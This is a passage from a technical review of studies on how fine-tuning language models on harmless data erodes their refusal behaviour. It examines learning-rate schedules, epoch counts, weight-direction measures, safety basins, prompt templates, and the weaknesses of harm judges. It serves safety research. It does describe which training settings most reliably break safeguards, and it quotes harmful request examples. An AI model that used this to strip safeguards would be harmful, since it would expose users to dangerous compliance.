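The table shows how much the first checkpoint of a five-epoch run can differ from a finished one-epoch run because of the learning-rate schedule. The sums are given as multiples of the peak rate times the number of steps in one epoch, and none of the schedules includes warm-up.

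| Schedule | Sum in a finished one-epoch run | Sum in the first epoch of five | Rate at the first of five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% of peak |
| Straight line down to zero | 0.50 | 0.90 | 80% of peak |
| Cosine curve down to zero | 0.50 | 0.97 | 90% of peak |

With a cosine schedule, the first checkpoint of the longer run has had nearly twice as much training by this measure as the finished one-epoch run. The one-epoch run also ends with very small steps that let the model settle, while the checkpoint is saved when the steps are still nearly full size. Someone who uses the checkpoint to predict the result of a one-epoch run could easily overestimate the damage.

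The learning-rate schedule also affects how much later epochs can change the model. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which compares ways of preserving safeguards, used three-epoch runs with warm-up over the first tenth of the steps, followed by cosine decay. Under this schedule, the first epoch accounts for 54% of the summed learning rate, the second 39% and the third only 7%. If harm depended on the total movement of the model's weights, it would appear to level off by the third epoch, even if another epoch at the full rate would have done much more damage.

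Kim and colleagues repeatedly multiplied the learning rate by 0.85, but they don't say how often. If they did so once per epoch, the later epochs in their comparison had the lowest learning rates. The rates over ten epochs would then add up to 5.4 times the first epoch's rate, and the total could never exceed 6.7 times that rate, however many epochs they ran.

The beginning of a run may matter more than its share of the sum suggests. According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), the learning rate times the square root of the loss on a batch limits how much a model can forget in that step. The loss is usually highest at the start, when the model is far from the answers it is learning. In their later paper on the first few tokens of an answer, Qi and colleagues added a ten-step warm-up to a protective training method because early steps at the full learning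 rate might break the alignment before the protection took effect.

### How firm the 2025 result is

The tuned models did worse on harmless prompts. Llama-2's success rate fell from 80.5% to 74.8%. The percentages fit a list of 210 prompts, so Llama-2 succeeded on 12 fewer prompts, Qwen on 18 fewer and Phi on 11 fewer. A loss of 12 could be chance, but all three models declined. In relative terms, Llama-2's success on harmless prompts fell by only 7%, while its unsafe answers on AdvBench fell by 71%, so general reluctance to answer can account for only a small part of that improvement. It could account for about half of the improvement on WildJailbreak, where the rate of unsafe answers fell by 15%.

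The group's own remedy is to keep a running average of the weights during training, starting from the original model, so that the resulting model changes less abruptly. On Dolly, this gave Llama-2 an attack success rate of 2.7% and kept its figure for harmless prompts at 80.0%.

Another objection is that the group used the same AdvBench list to choose the best model and to report its rate. They had tried many combinations of settings and plotted each one's AdvBench rate against its task score. The lowest of many noisy results is partly lucky, so a new test would probably give a somewhat higher rate. Llama-2 did improve less on the other lists, and its rate on a test of toxic text rose slightly, from 5.7% to 6.4%. But luck can't explain the whole improvement, since Qwen and Phi improved on SafetyInstruct by at least as large a proportion as on AdvBench.

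The findings also depend heavily on keyword matching. The group's list of refusal phrases includes "illegal", "Hello!" and "As an", so a harmful answer containing the words "As an alternative" would count as safe. The group also had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5, where 1 is a refusal. The average for Llama-2 on Dolly fell from 1.594 to 1.338. Measured from the lowest possible score, that is a reduction of 43%, compared with 71% by keywords. The change is in the same direction under both measures but looks considerably smaller with GPT-4o's scores.

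Kim and colleagues give one figure for each setting, without error bars, and mention no repeated runs or seeds. If seeds varied as much as in the worst case Fraser and colleagues reported, the margin of error for a difference between two single runs would be about ±11 points. Llama-2's fall of 11.3 points on Dolly would then be borderline, but Qwen's fall of 50 points and Phi's of 31 would still be far outside the margin. The fall from 15.56% to 8.56% is the most doubtful. If the two figures come from separate runs, a standard deviation between seeds of just over 2.5 points would make it statistically insignificant. The evidence that lower rates reduce the damage is therefore much stronger than the evidence that extra epochs then repair it.

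### Does a lower rate always help?

Other experiments support the main claim about learning rates. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) describes training on small sets of harmless Dolly examples chosen because they do unusual damage to safety. Harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the paper recommends a lower rate as a simple precaution.

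Joshi and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they averaged over three seeds and measured both task quality and earlier abilities. In one comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose the right software tools for a request. With the gentler settings, the model scored about one point lower on the new task but more than nine points higher on a set of older abilities. Serious damage began early in training, so they conclude that training for fewer epochs would not have prevented it. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues reported for high learning rates. At low rates, however, a third epoch barely changed the older abilities, so the improvement with extra epochs did not reappear.

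The two groups also disagree about small batches. Kim and colleagues blame them for some of the harm, but Joshi and colleagues found that batches of 16 did no extra damage at low learning rates and often helped the model learn the new task. Small batches may be a problem mainly when the learning rate is too high.

A lower learning rate can even do more damage. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on reasoning at two rates. The model scored 90.5% on problems like those it had trained on after one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and 88.9% after two epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁵. Its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% before training to 54.3% at the higher rate and 41.6% at the lower one. This was a pretrained model without safety training, so the result is not direct evidence about refusals, but it shows that a lower rate does not protect every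 ability.

Some tasks may have no setting that is both safe and useful. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on American bar exam questions, the settings with the best overall balance raised its exam score by 23.3 points but lowered its accuracy on a test of refusing harmful prompts from 77.2% to 65.2%. When they limited the average loss across all the older abilities to three points, ordinary fine-tuning raised the exam score by only 7.3 points.

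## Inside a training run: when the safeguards give way

Most experiments on benign fine-tuning test the model after whole epochs, so hundreds of steps can pass between tests. In that time a model could lose its safeguards steadily, lose them all within a few dozen steps, or lose them and partly recover them. Three studies from 2026 examine the timing more closely. One also tracks the direction in which the weights move, which Joshi and colleagues' distance measures left out.

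### A danger direction and a safety direction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and saved a checkpoint every 150 steps. They wanted to know whether the weights were moving towards those of a harmful model. To get a reference point, they trained a copy of the original model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracted the original weights from the result:

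V_danger = θ_harmful − θ₀

They built two such directions, using unsafe examples from the public datasets Aegis and BeaverTails. For the safety direction, they trained another copy on pairs of answers that taught safer behaviour, using direct preference optimisation, which teaches the model to favour the better answer in each pair. They again subtracted the original weights.

The drift at step t is Δθₜ = θₜ − θ₀, and its projection onto a direction V is

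p(t) = Δθₜ · V/‖V‖ = ‖Δθₜ‖ cos φ

The dot product multiplies the drift and V weight by weight and adds the results, ‖V‖ is the length of V, and φ is the angle between the drift and V. The projection measures how far the model has moved along V, excluding any sideways movement. It can grow because the weights move further or because their path turns towards V. The paper doesn't give the total length of the drift, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

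The safety score is the average rating that a separate reward model gives to the language model's temperature-0 answers to a list of harmful questions. A higher score means safer answers. The score is not a percentage of refusals, and it can fall below zero.

### Two phases

At first, the projection onto the danger directions rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The projection then grew more slowly, but the score dropped from 4 to below 1. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout, so the model did not become less safe by moving backward along that direction.

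With batches of 8, an epoch takes 625 steps and the full ten epochs take 6,250. Wang and colleagues list the five checkpoints after which the score fell fastest per unit of drift. For the Aegis direction, these are at steps 3,150, 4,200, 5,250, 5,700 and 5,850, in the sixth, seventh, ninth and tenth epochs. The BeaverTails list is the same except that step 3,750, the end of the sixth epoch, replaces step 3,150. A test after one epoch would very probably have come during the gentle phase and given a score between 4 and 5.

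The collapse may have come earlier than the list suggests. The list ranks checkpoints by the change in score divided by the change in drift, so when drift is slow, a small random change in score produces a large ratio.

The group repeated the analysis with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B, and on Alpaca as well as Dolly. Five of the six combinations of model and dataset showed the two phases. The exception was Llama-3.1 on Alpaca, whose score declined more evenly. The paper does not report the spread between seeds.

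So far this is a correlation between drift and safety. To test the directions themselves, the group intervened on the weights, adding a multiple of V to the original model:

θ(α) = θ₀ + αV

Moving further along either danger direction was enough to lower the safety score in all three models. Moving along the safety direction raised the score in two of them, but not consistently in Llama-2, which was already very safe.

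This part of the drift may not be what weakened the models trained on Dolly and Alpaca. The group could have checked by subtracting the danger component from a fine-tuned model and seeing whether the refusals came back, but they report no such test. Training on unsafe examples also teaches ordinary things, such as the format and length of the answers, and harmless data may move the weights the same way only because it teaches those things too.

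### The safety basin

Wang and colleagues link the gentle first phase to the safety basin, the region of safe weights that Kim and colleagues also invoked. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They made random changes to the weights of four chat models, scaling each change layer by layer so that a multiplier of 0.1 altered every layer by 10% of its own length. At each of several multipliers from −0.5 to 0.5, they sent the model 80 AdvBench requests and counted refusal phrases.

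Small changes left refusals at their original level. Beyond a certain size, which marks the edge of the basin, refusals collapsed almost at once, while scores on knowledge tests declined more gradually.

With a multiplier of −0.25, Llama-2 solved a simple money problem correctly but also began a tutorial on creating computer viruses. At +0.25 it still refused to write the tutorial. At either extreme it wrote gibberish, which keyword matching counts as unsafe. The far ends of the curve therefore reflect a collapse in capability, but the model leaves the basin before that point. The 13-billion-weight Llama-2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

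Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. Each epoch moved the model further from its starting point, until it was outside the basin. When they added 100 safe examples, the model was still inside the basin after ten epochs, so the number of epochs alone did not determine whether it left. These results are weak evidence of how quickly training on harmless data would move a model out of the basin, because the runs included harmful data.

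How far a model's weights can move before leaving the safety basin also depends on the direction. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an alignment direction as the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned counterpart. Llama-2 stayed safe when its weights moved far along this direction, but became unsafe after short moves along directions learned from harmful data. A basin this narrow in some directions would explain why total distance predicts damage poorly.

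Yang and colleagues go further and treat every direction at right angles to the alignment direction as dangerous. This is harder to justify, because almost any two directions are nearly at right angles in a model with billions of weights. They measured random directions and found them within half a degree of a right angle to the alignment direction, yet Peng and colleagues had found that models tolerate moderate random changes.

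### A cliff or a steep curve

A sudden loss of safety doesn't require an edge. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that what looks like sudden failure is a smooth curve that starts very flat. They assume that safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions in the weights. Close to the original model, the loss of safety is

L ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F measures how strongly a change in each direction affects the answers to safety prompts. If the model has moved a distance s into the sensitive directions, L grows with s².

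For very small steps of plain gradient descent, the drift after training time t is approximately

Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

Here g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose g initially has no component in the sensitive directions, as one might expect when the task is unrelated to safety. The first term then adds nothing to s, but the second term can still bend the path into those directions, so s grows with t² and L with t⁴.

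On this account, doubling the training multiplies the loss by 16, and the loss after one epoch is a ten-thousandth of the loss after ten. Few tests could detect such a small loss early in training.

The result applies only early in training, and L measures changes in the probabilities of answers, not the share of harmful requests a model fulfils. Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and whether movement along those directions predicts which datasets do damage. The movement mostly predicted damage in full fine-tuning, but not clearly with LoRA. They did not measure safety over the course of a run, so the fourth-power prediction is untested. The Qwen run fits the theory imperfectly, because the danger drift was fastest at the start, whereas the theory predicts that movement into the sensitive directions starts slowly. However, the danger directions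 may not be the sensitive ones.

Testing at temperature 0 can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Let m be the model's preference for opening with a refusal over opening with compliance, measured as a difference in log-probability. If these are the only two options, the chance of a refusal at temperature 1 is

1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

As m falls from 2 to −2, the model's chance of refusing falls smoothly from 88% to 12%. At temperature 0, the model refuses every time until m reaches zero, then stops refusing entirely. The average refusal rate over many requests changes less abruptly, but it still falls steeply if m crosses zero for most of them at about the same stage of training.

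### What a one-epoch test can miss

The consequence for one-epoch tests is similar whether safety is lost at a sharp threshold or along a steep curve. Let d be the drift after one epoch and d* the drift at which safety starts to fail quickly. If d is below d*, the test shows little or no harm, but it doesn't show how close the model came to d*, and a second epoch might take it past that point. If d is well above d*, the test shows serious harm, and further epochs may add little.

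The same model and data could seem safe after one epoch at a low learning rate and badly damaged after one epoch at a higher rate. Wang and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the tracked runs and ten times that in other experiments. At the higher rate, the limit on how far a weight can move is as large after one epoch as after ten at the lower rate.

The size of the dataset could also affect how much safety the model lost. The group trained Qwen3-8B, which had an original safety score of about 5, for ten epochs on Alpaca samples of different sizes. With 3,000 examples, the projection onto the BeaverTails direction ended at about 8 and the safety score at 3.8. With 50,000 examples, the projection ended at about 12 and the score at −0.3. With the larger sample, the drift was about 50% greater and the safety score fell more than four times as far.

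A steep curve also makes repeated runs disagree more. If small random differences change the drift d, the resulting variance in the safety score S is approximately

Var(S) ≈ (slope)² × Var(d)

The score fell by about 0.17 points per unit of drift in the gentle phase on Dolly and by about 1 point per unit, six times as much, between the smallest and largest Alpaca runs. The same variation in drift would then produce six times the standard deviation in the score. Two or three runs with different seeds might agree closely after one epoch and differ widely after two. The paper has no repeated runs to test this prediction.

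### One hundred examples and five thousand

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared small and large amounts of fine-tuning on harmless data, always for five epochs. They tuned two models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, both by updating all the weights and with LoRA. The attack success rates below are averages over two seeds on HEx-PHI, the list of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues. The step counts are calculated from the batch sizes.

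| Model and method | Steps, 100 examples | Steps, 5,000 examples | Attack success before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 25 | 1,250 | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 15 to 20 | about 780 | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 25 | 1,250 | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 15 to 20 | about 780 | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

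When fine-tuning could change all the weights, most of the loss of safety happened within 25 steps, and it persisted in the longer runs. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent it. Versions that started at 0% reached 60% to 86% after training on 100 examples.

Guo and colleagues describe the similar results at 100 and 5,000 examples as a phase transition, but they report no tests between the start of training and step 25. Any curve that rises quickly and levels off before then would give the same two results. The later figure for Llama also comes from a badly damaged model. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

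The LoRA results are better evidence about timing, because Llama's MMLU score was still 65.3% after 5,000 examples. Someone who tested only five epochs on 100 examples would have concluded that the training was harmless. The attack success rate rose gradually at the intermediate sizes of 500 and 1,000 examples. Larger datasets are also more varied, so the number of steps may not be the only cause of the increase.

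The safeguards gave way early here and late in Qwen3-8B, but the two runs may have had similar amounts of training by that point. By Thinking Machines' rule, the full fine-tuning learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a LoRA learning rate 100 to 150 times the one in the Qwen3-8B run. The 25 steps here would then equal roughly 2,500 to 3,750 steps of that run, or four to six epochs. The models differ, so this is only a plausibility check.

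The group also examined how fine-tuning on the 100 examples had changed the inside of the aligned Llama model. They first converted each layer's hidden state into scores for possible next words. Scores for words that open a refusal still rose in the later layers, but words that open a compliant answer ended up with higher scores. This evidence is correlational, so they then copied hidden states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the first position of the answer. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing.

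That number is less impressive than it sounds, because almost nothing happens between the final layer and the choice of word, so copying that layer's state from the aligned model nearly guarantees the aligned model's choice. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative because it suggests that the difference arises late in the network. These results don't show when during training the change occurred.

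The loss of safety persisted through further harmless training but was easy to reverse. Ten safety examples brought attack success down to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 did the same after the 5,000-example runs. The paper doesn't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, so some of this recovery could come from the models refusing more requests in general.

### A rise and fall within the first epoch

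*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from an unrelated group, tracked Llama-3.2-3B through up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples in batches of 4, an epoch takes 250 steps, so the longest runs cover four epochs. Training on ordinary Alpaca examples had almost no effect on safety. At step 1,000, only 4% of answers to AdvBench requests lacked a refusal phrase, and a judge model gave an average harm score of 1.04 on the five-point scale of Qi and colleagues.

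The result was very different when the group reworded harmless prompts so that the model at first tended to refuse them, but kept the original harmless answers. The average harm score was 2.56 at step 300, early in the second epoch, and 2.47 at step 1,000, the end of the fourth, so the loss of safety appeared early and persisted. At step 1,000, 94% of answers lacked a refusal phrase, but the middling harm score means many gave little real help.

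In one variant, the altered prompts shared an obvious surface cue. Harmful compliance rose early and then largely disappeared by step 300. Much of this rise and fall happened within the first epoch, so a test at the end of the epoch would have detected only the harmful compliance that remained. A model that has become unsafe can evidently recover without any safety data, which would not be expected if safety were lost permanently past some threshold.

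A threshold did appear in the mix of data. When reworded prompts made up half of the 1,000 examples, 15% of the final answers lacked a refusal phrase. That figure was 30% when reworded prompts made up 70% of the examples, and 72% when they made up 90%.

In these experiments, the group changed the prompts while holding the model and the amount of training fixed. In the most closely matched test, four datasets had the same source examples and answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of their prompts. After 250 steps, the harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The group ran this test with one seed, so the overall rise is more trustworthy than the small difference between the middle two scores.

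The ordinary Alpaca run is evidence against a fixed limit on how far a model's weights can move before its safeguards give way. Its learning rate was 20 times that of the Qwen3-8B run, so each trained weight could move about three times as far in 1,000 steps as Qwen's could in 6,250, yet the model kept refusing harmful requests. The two runs used different models and tests, and either difference could explain some of the contrast.

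Wang, Hu and colleagues also measured how closely the direction of each update to one set of attention matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, after 25 steps on 100 examples, matched the updates from two harmful datasets. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, the reworded data scored 0.14 and 0.30, and the ordinary versions of the same examples scored 0.11 and 0.29. Ordinary fine-tuning moved these weights towards the harmful models almost as directly as the damaging reworded data did, so a rising projection onto a danger direction like those in the Qwen study is not by itself a sign that the safeguards are failing.

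## Training until the task is learned: two studies with opposite trends

Most of the experiments so far fixed the amount of training in advance. In *Safety Offset Learning*, for example, Wang and colleagues took their main results from step 300, a fifth of the way through the second epoch. They measured safety but made no general claim about whether the models stayed useful.

People who fine-tune a model for a product usually try several settings, test each version on the task and deploy the one that does best. If safety tests are meant to describe deployed models, the number of epochs should therefore be chosen by task performance. Two groups have designed experiments on this principle. Harm grew with further epochs in one study, while in the other it mostly rose at first and then fell.

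### Data that improves the model

The earlier study is now of historical interest because it used models from 2023. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) objected that the first experiments on harmless data had no clear purpose. Llama-2-7b-Chat could already follow instructions well, so a developer had little reason to train it on a general collection like Alpaca.

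They checked this with AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well a model follows instructions. The original model had a win rate of 82.9%. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca at the standard learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered it to 26.3%, and LoRA lowered it to 26.5%. A version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4 lowered it less, to between 70% and 74%. By this test, a developer would do best not to train on Alpaca at all, so it makes little sense to ask how many epochs the task needs with that dataset.

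### Six epochs of school mathematics

Lyu and colleagues' main experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. It has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. They chose a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and six epochs because these gave Llama-2 good accuracy, then trained with three seeds.

They tested safety with AdvBench and their own new list, DirectHarm4, which has 100 requests each about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. Their attack success rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5.

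With a plain chat format, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 33.4%, and attack success on DirectHarm4 rose from 2.75% to 11.0%, or from 11 requests to 44. The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.8 points, so random variation between training runs does not explain the rise. On AdvBench, however, the rate barely changed, from 0.19% to 0.26%. Lyu and colleagues had chosen the four DirectHarm4 topics because fine-tuned models often failed on them. DirectHarm4 therefore exaggerates the average loss of safety, but testing on AdvBench alone would not have revealed it.

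They also tested the model after each epoch, but published those results only as a plot of attack success against accuracy. The two generally rose together, and the model was already less safe after the first epoch. Fraser and colleagues cite this plot as their evidence that harm grows with the number of epochs. It covers only one model and one dataset, and Lyu and colleagues drew it for another purpose, to see whether stopping early could protect a model as well as their own remedy.

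### The same accuracy with different prompts

That remedy concerns the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each user's message. A template can mark where the message begins and ends and add standing instructions. Meta's recommended safety prompt for Llama-2, for instance, includes instructions to be helpful but avoid harmful content. Lyu and colleagues repeated the six-epoch training with five templates. In the table, attack success is measured on DirectHarm4, and each model was tested with the template it had trained on.

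| Template | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15.3% | 33.0% | 11.75% | 40.1% |
| Alpaca instructions, text | 9.1% | 34.0% | 16.25% | 57.5% |
| Plain chat | 20.3% | 33.4% | 2.75% | 11.0% |
| Alpaca instructions, chat | 20.6% | 33.1% | 4.75% | 46.4% |
| Chat with safety prompt | 6.5% | 33.5% | 0% | 18.1% |

All five versions were trained for the same number of epochs and ended within about a point of each other in accuracy, yet their attack success rates ranged from 11.0% to 57.5%. The accuracy a model is trained to reach therefore does not determine how much safety it loses. Qi and colleagues used the fourth template in 2023, so some of the differences between their results and later ones may come from the prompt.

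The safety prompt kept the original model's attack success at 0%, but training and testing with it led to higher attack success than training and testing with the plain chat template. When Lyu and colleagues trained with the plain template and added the safety prompt only for testing, attack success was 1.1% and accuracy was 30.0%. In their plot, this combination was safer than stopping the ordinary training at any epoch, though they do not know why.

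Whether a single epoch looked harmless or damaging also depended on the template. The group trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K for one epoch (about 1,870 steps at a batch size of 4). Attack success on DirectHarm4 fell from 27.25% to 22.75% with the plain chat template, but rose from 0.75% to 27.0% with the safety prompt in both training and testing.

### Three tasks with three epoch counts

Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on ChatDoctor, which contains about 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and on OpenOrca, which pairs questions with explanations from OpenAI's models. The table compares the DirectHarm4 results for these two datasets with those for GSM8K, again with the same template in training and testing.

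| Dataset | Examples | Epochs | Learning rate | Plain chat, before and after | Safety prompt, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 6 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.75% → 11.0% | 0% → 18.1% |
| ChatDoctor | about 100,000 | 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5% → 3.05% | 1.05% → 3.75% |
| OpenOrca | 600,000 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.75% → 36.25% | 0.75% → 21.5% |

One epoch on OpenOrca did the most damage with either template. It covered about 13 times as many examples as six epochs on GSM8K, counting repeats, although at a lower learning rate. The number of examples alone does not explain the results either, because three epochs on ChatDoctor covered about 300,000 examples and changed little. The OpenOrca figures come from one run.

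The group said they chose the number of epochs based on task performance for GSM8K only. For ChatDoctor they copied an earlier recipe, and for OpenOrca they were constrained by cost, since one epoch took more than 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Testing a model's safety with one template and one list of requests cost more than $5 in OpenAI fees, which was another reason they could not repeat most runs with new seeds.

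### Five epochs on current small models

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues made the more systematic case for letting the task determine the training settings. They argue that arbitrary settings make it hard to generalize about safety or to compare methods of protecting it. For example, the papers that introduced SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two widely cited protective methods, used different learning rates, LoRA ranks, epoch counts, harmful questions and judges.

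The group started from instruction-tuned versions of four models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They chose a sample of Alpaca and four datasets whose answers a program can check. GSM8K and a set of 10,000 science questions require written reasoning. ARC has multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ asks for a true-or-false answer about a passage.

They tried LoRA at ranks 16 and 64, applied either to two kinds of attention matrix or to all the linear layers. Testing these four settings on 20 combinations of model and dataset took 80 runs. Each run lasted five epochs, with a checkpoint after each epoch. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, and alpha equalled the rank, so the LoRA scaling ratio was 1. At the usual batch size of 16, an epoch took about 140 steps on ARC and about 800 on Alpaca.

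Accuracy kept rising in nearly every combination, so the final checkpoint was usually the most accurate and the one a developer would most likely deploy. Safety generally worsened during the first two epochs and then improved. Only Llama-3.2-1B ended with a higher average harmfulness rate than it started with. The two larger models ended close to their original rates, and Qwen3-4B ended below its original rate, which had been unusually high.

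The next table gives some results for the most accurate checkpoint of each kind. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers to 1,840 requests, and the harmfulness rate is the share it marked unsafe.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 9.7% | 35.8% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BoolQ | 42.1% | 87.3% | 9.4% | 17.1% |
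| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science questions | 48.1% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | BoolQ | 87.2% | 90.1% | 27.0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | ARC | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 44.4% | 76.8% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC | 86.4% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 35.8% |

Many of the changes are small. At rates this low, the difference between two models has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 to 2 points from the choice of requests alone, so a rise from 9.4% to 11.2% could be noise.

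On GSM8K, the dataset common to both studies, the results are more alike than the opposite trends imply. Llama-2 ended about 8 points less safe than it began in the 2024 study, and Llama-3.1-8B ended about 2 points less safe in the 2026 study. The results differ in how safety changed between the first epoch and the last. Because the studies used different models, requests, judges and learning rates, this can't be attributed to any single difference between them.

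### Smaller steps towards the end

Vishnubhotla and colleagues write that longer training improves task performance and "in turn has a favorable effect on safety", but say the mechanism is unclear. Their results show only that accuracy rose while harmfulness fell.

The learning-rate schedule is another possible cause. The rate rose during the first 5% of the steps and then fell linearly to zero. The table shows each epoch's share of the run's summed learning rate.

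| Epoch | Share of the summed learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

Safety worsened during the two epochs that account for 62% of the total and improved as the steps became smaller. The large early steps may have disrupted the model's refusals, and the smaller ones may have let the model settle. Runs at a constant learning rate would show whether the schedule matters, but every run in the study used the same schedule.

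### One-word answers to harmful requests

The largest changes in harmfulness are the least reliable. After training on ARC, the Qwen models answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard often marked these answers unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think this happened because the exchanges were too unlike those Llama Guard was trained on. The apparent rise from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B therefore mostly shows that the model had stopped answering properly.

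In one of their examples, a user says he has murdered a friend and asks for a guide to destroying the evidence. The original Llama-3.1-8B first refused but then gave tips on cleaning clothes. After training on BoolQ, the model answered only "FALSE". Llama Guard marked both replies unsafe.

Very little text was enough to produce this behavior. Each of ARC's 2,201 training questions has a one-token answer, so five epochs contain about 11,000 answer tokens, roughly as many as 16 answers from the Alpaca sample.

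To detect incoherent answers, the group used an older model, GPT-2, to compute the perplexity of each reply:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply and pᵢ is the probability GPT-2 gives to token i. For a one-token reply, the perplexity is 1/p₁, which is very large when GPT-2 gives that token a very low probability. Among the Qwen3-4B checkpoints, higher perplexity was correlated with a higher harmfulness rate. The group recommends reporting perplexity alongside every safety result.

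The same problem could make a model look safer. BoolQ also teaches one-word answers, yet the most accurate Qwen3-4B checkpoint on BoolQ had a harmfulness rate of only 5.2%. Both Qwen models' harmfulness rates varied widely between checkpoints on ARC and BoolQ. If Llama Guard labels one kind of meaningless reply unsafe and another safe, a model that switches from the first kind to the second will seem to recover its safety. Hawkins and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with multilingual models, whose compliance often fell to zero after five epochs, most likely because they had lost capability.

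The recovery is easier to believe for the datasets with full written answers. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Alpaca, GSM8K or the science questions, harmfulness generally fell over the epochs on all four lists of test requests, although the final model was safer than the original on only some of the lists.

### Less harmful but more compliant

A model's harmfulness rate can fall without the model refusing more often. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Alpaca, its harmfulness fell after the first epoch while its compliance rose overall. Either the later answers were milder or they were too poor to be dangerous.

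This removes part of the conflict with the 2025 study, in which Fraser and colleagues found that compliance held steady or rose over five epochs. They used the SORRY-Bench judge, and one of their models was also a Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca. Measured with that judge, compliance did not fall with further epochs in either study. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 runs may have started from a version of the model without assistant training.

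The two judges agreed more closely on the larger models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that small models write less coherent answers, which are harder to label. If so, the late improvement in the larger models is more likely to be real. However, they compared the judges only on text-answer datasets and report no human labels for the checkpoints.

### What the shaded bands measure

The main graphs in the 2026 study show an average line for each model and dataset, with a shaded band for the standard deviation across the four LoRA settings. The band does not measure variation between repeated runs, and the paper describes no repeated runs with different seeds.

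If each setting has one run with its own random choices, the variance behind the band is approximately

s² ≈ σ²(settings) + σ²(seeds)

A wide band could mean that the LoRA settings matter, that training is noisy, or both, while a narrow one would suggest that neither has much effect. But if all four runs used the same seed, they would have seen the examples in the same order, and any effect of that order would shift the whole line without widening the band.

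Averaging across settings also hides when each run reached its worst point. Training all the linear layers at rank 64 updates far more parameters than training two kinds of matrix at rank 16, so one setting could be at its worst in the first epoch and another in the third. The average would then show a gradual rise and fall that none of the four runs had.

### A flat trend at a low learning rate

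Another experiment showed no trend in either direction. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat with LoRA on seven datasets with checkable answers, including GSM8K. Their main runs lasted one epoch at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Every model fine-tuned on ordinary task data had an attack success rate of 0% on the 520 AdvBench requests. On a second list of harmful questions, the rates were between 14% and 18%, slightly below the original model's 19%. If the fine-tuned models had started giving only one-word answers that the judge rated as safe, their rates on the second list would probably have fallen much further below 19%.

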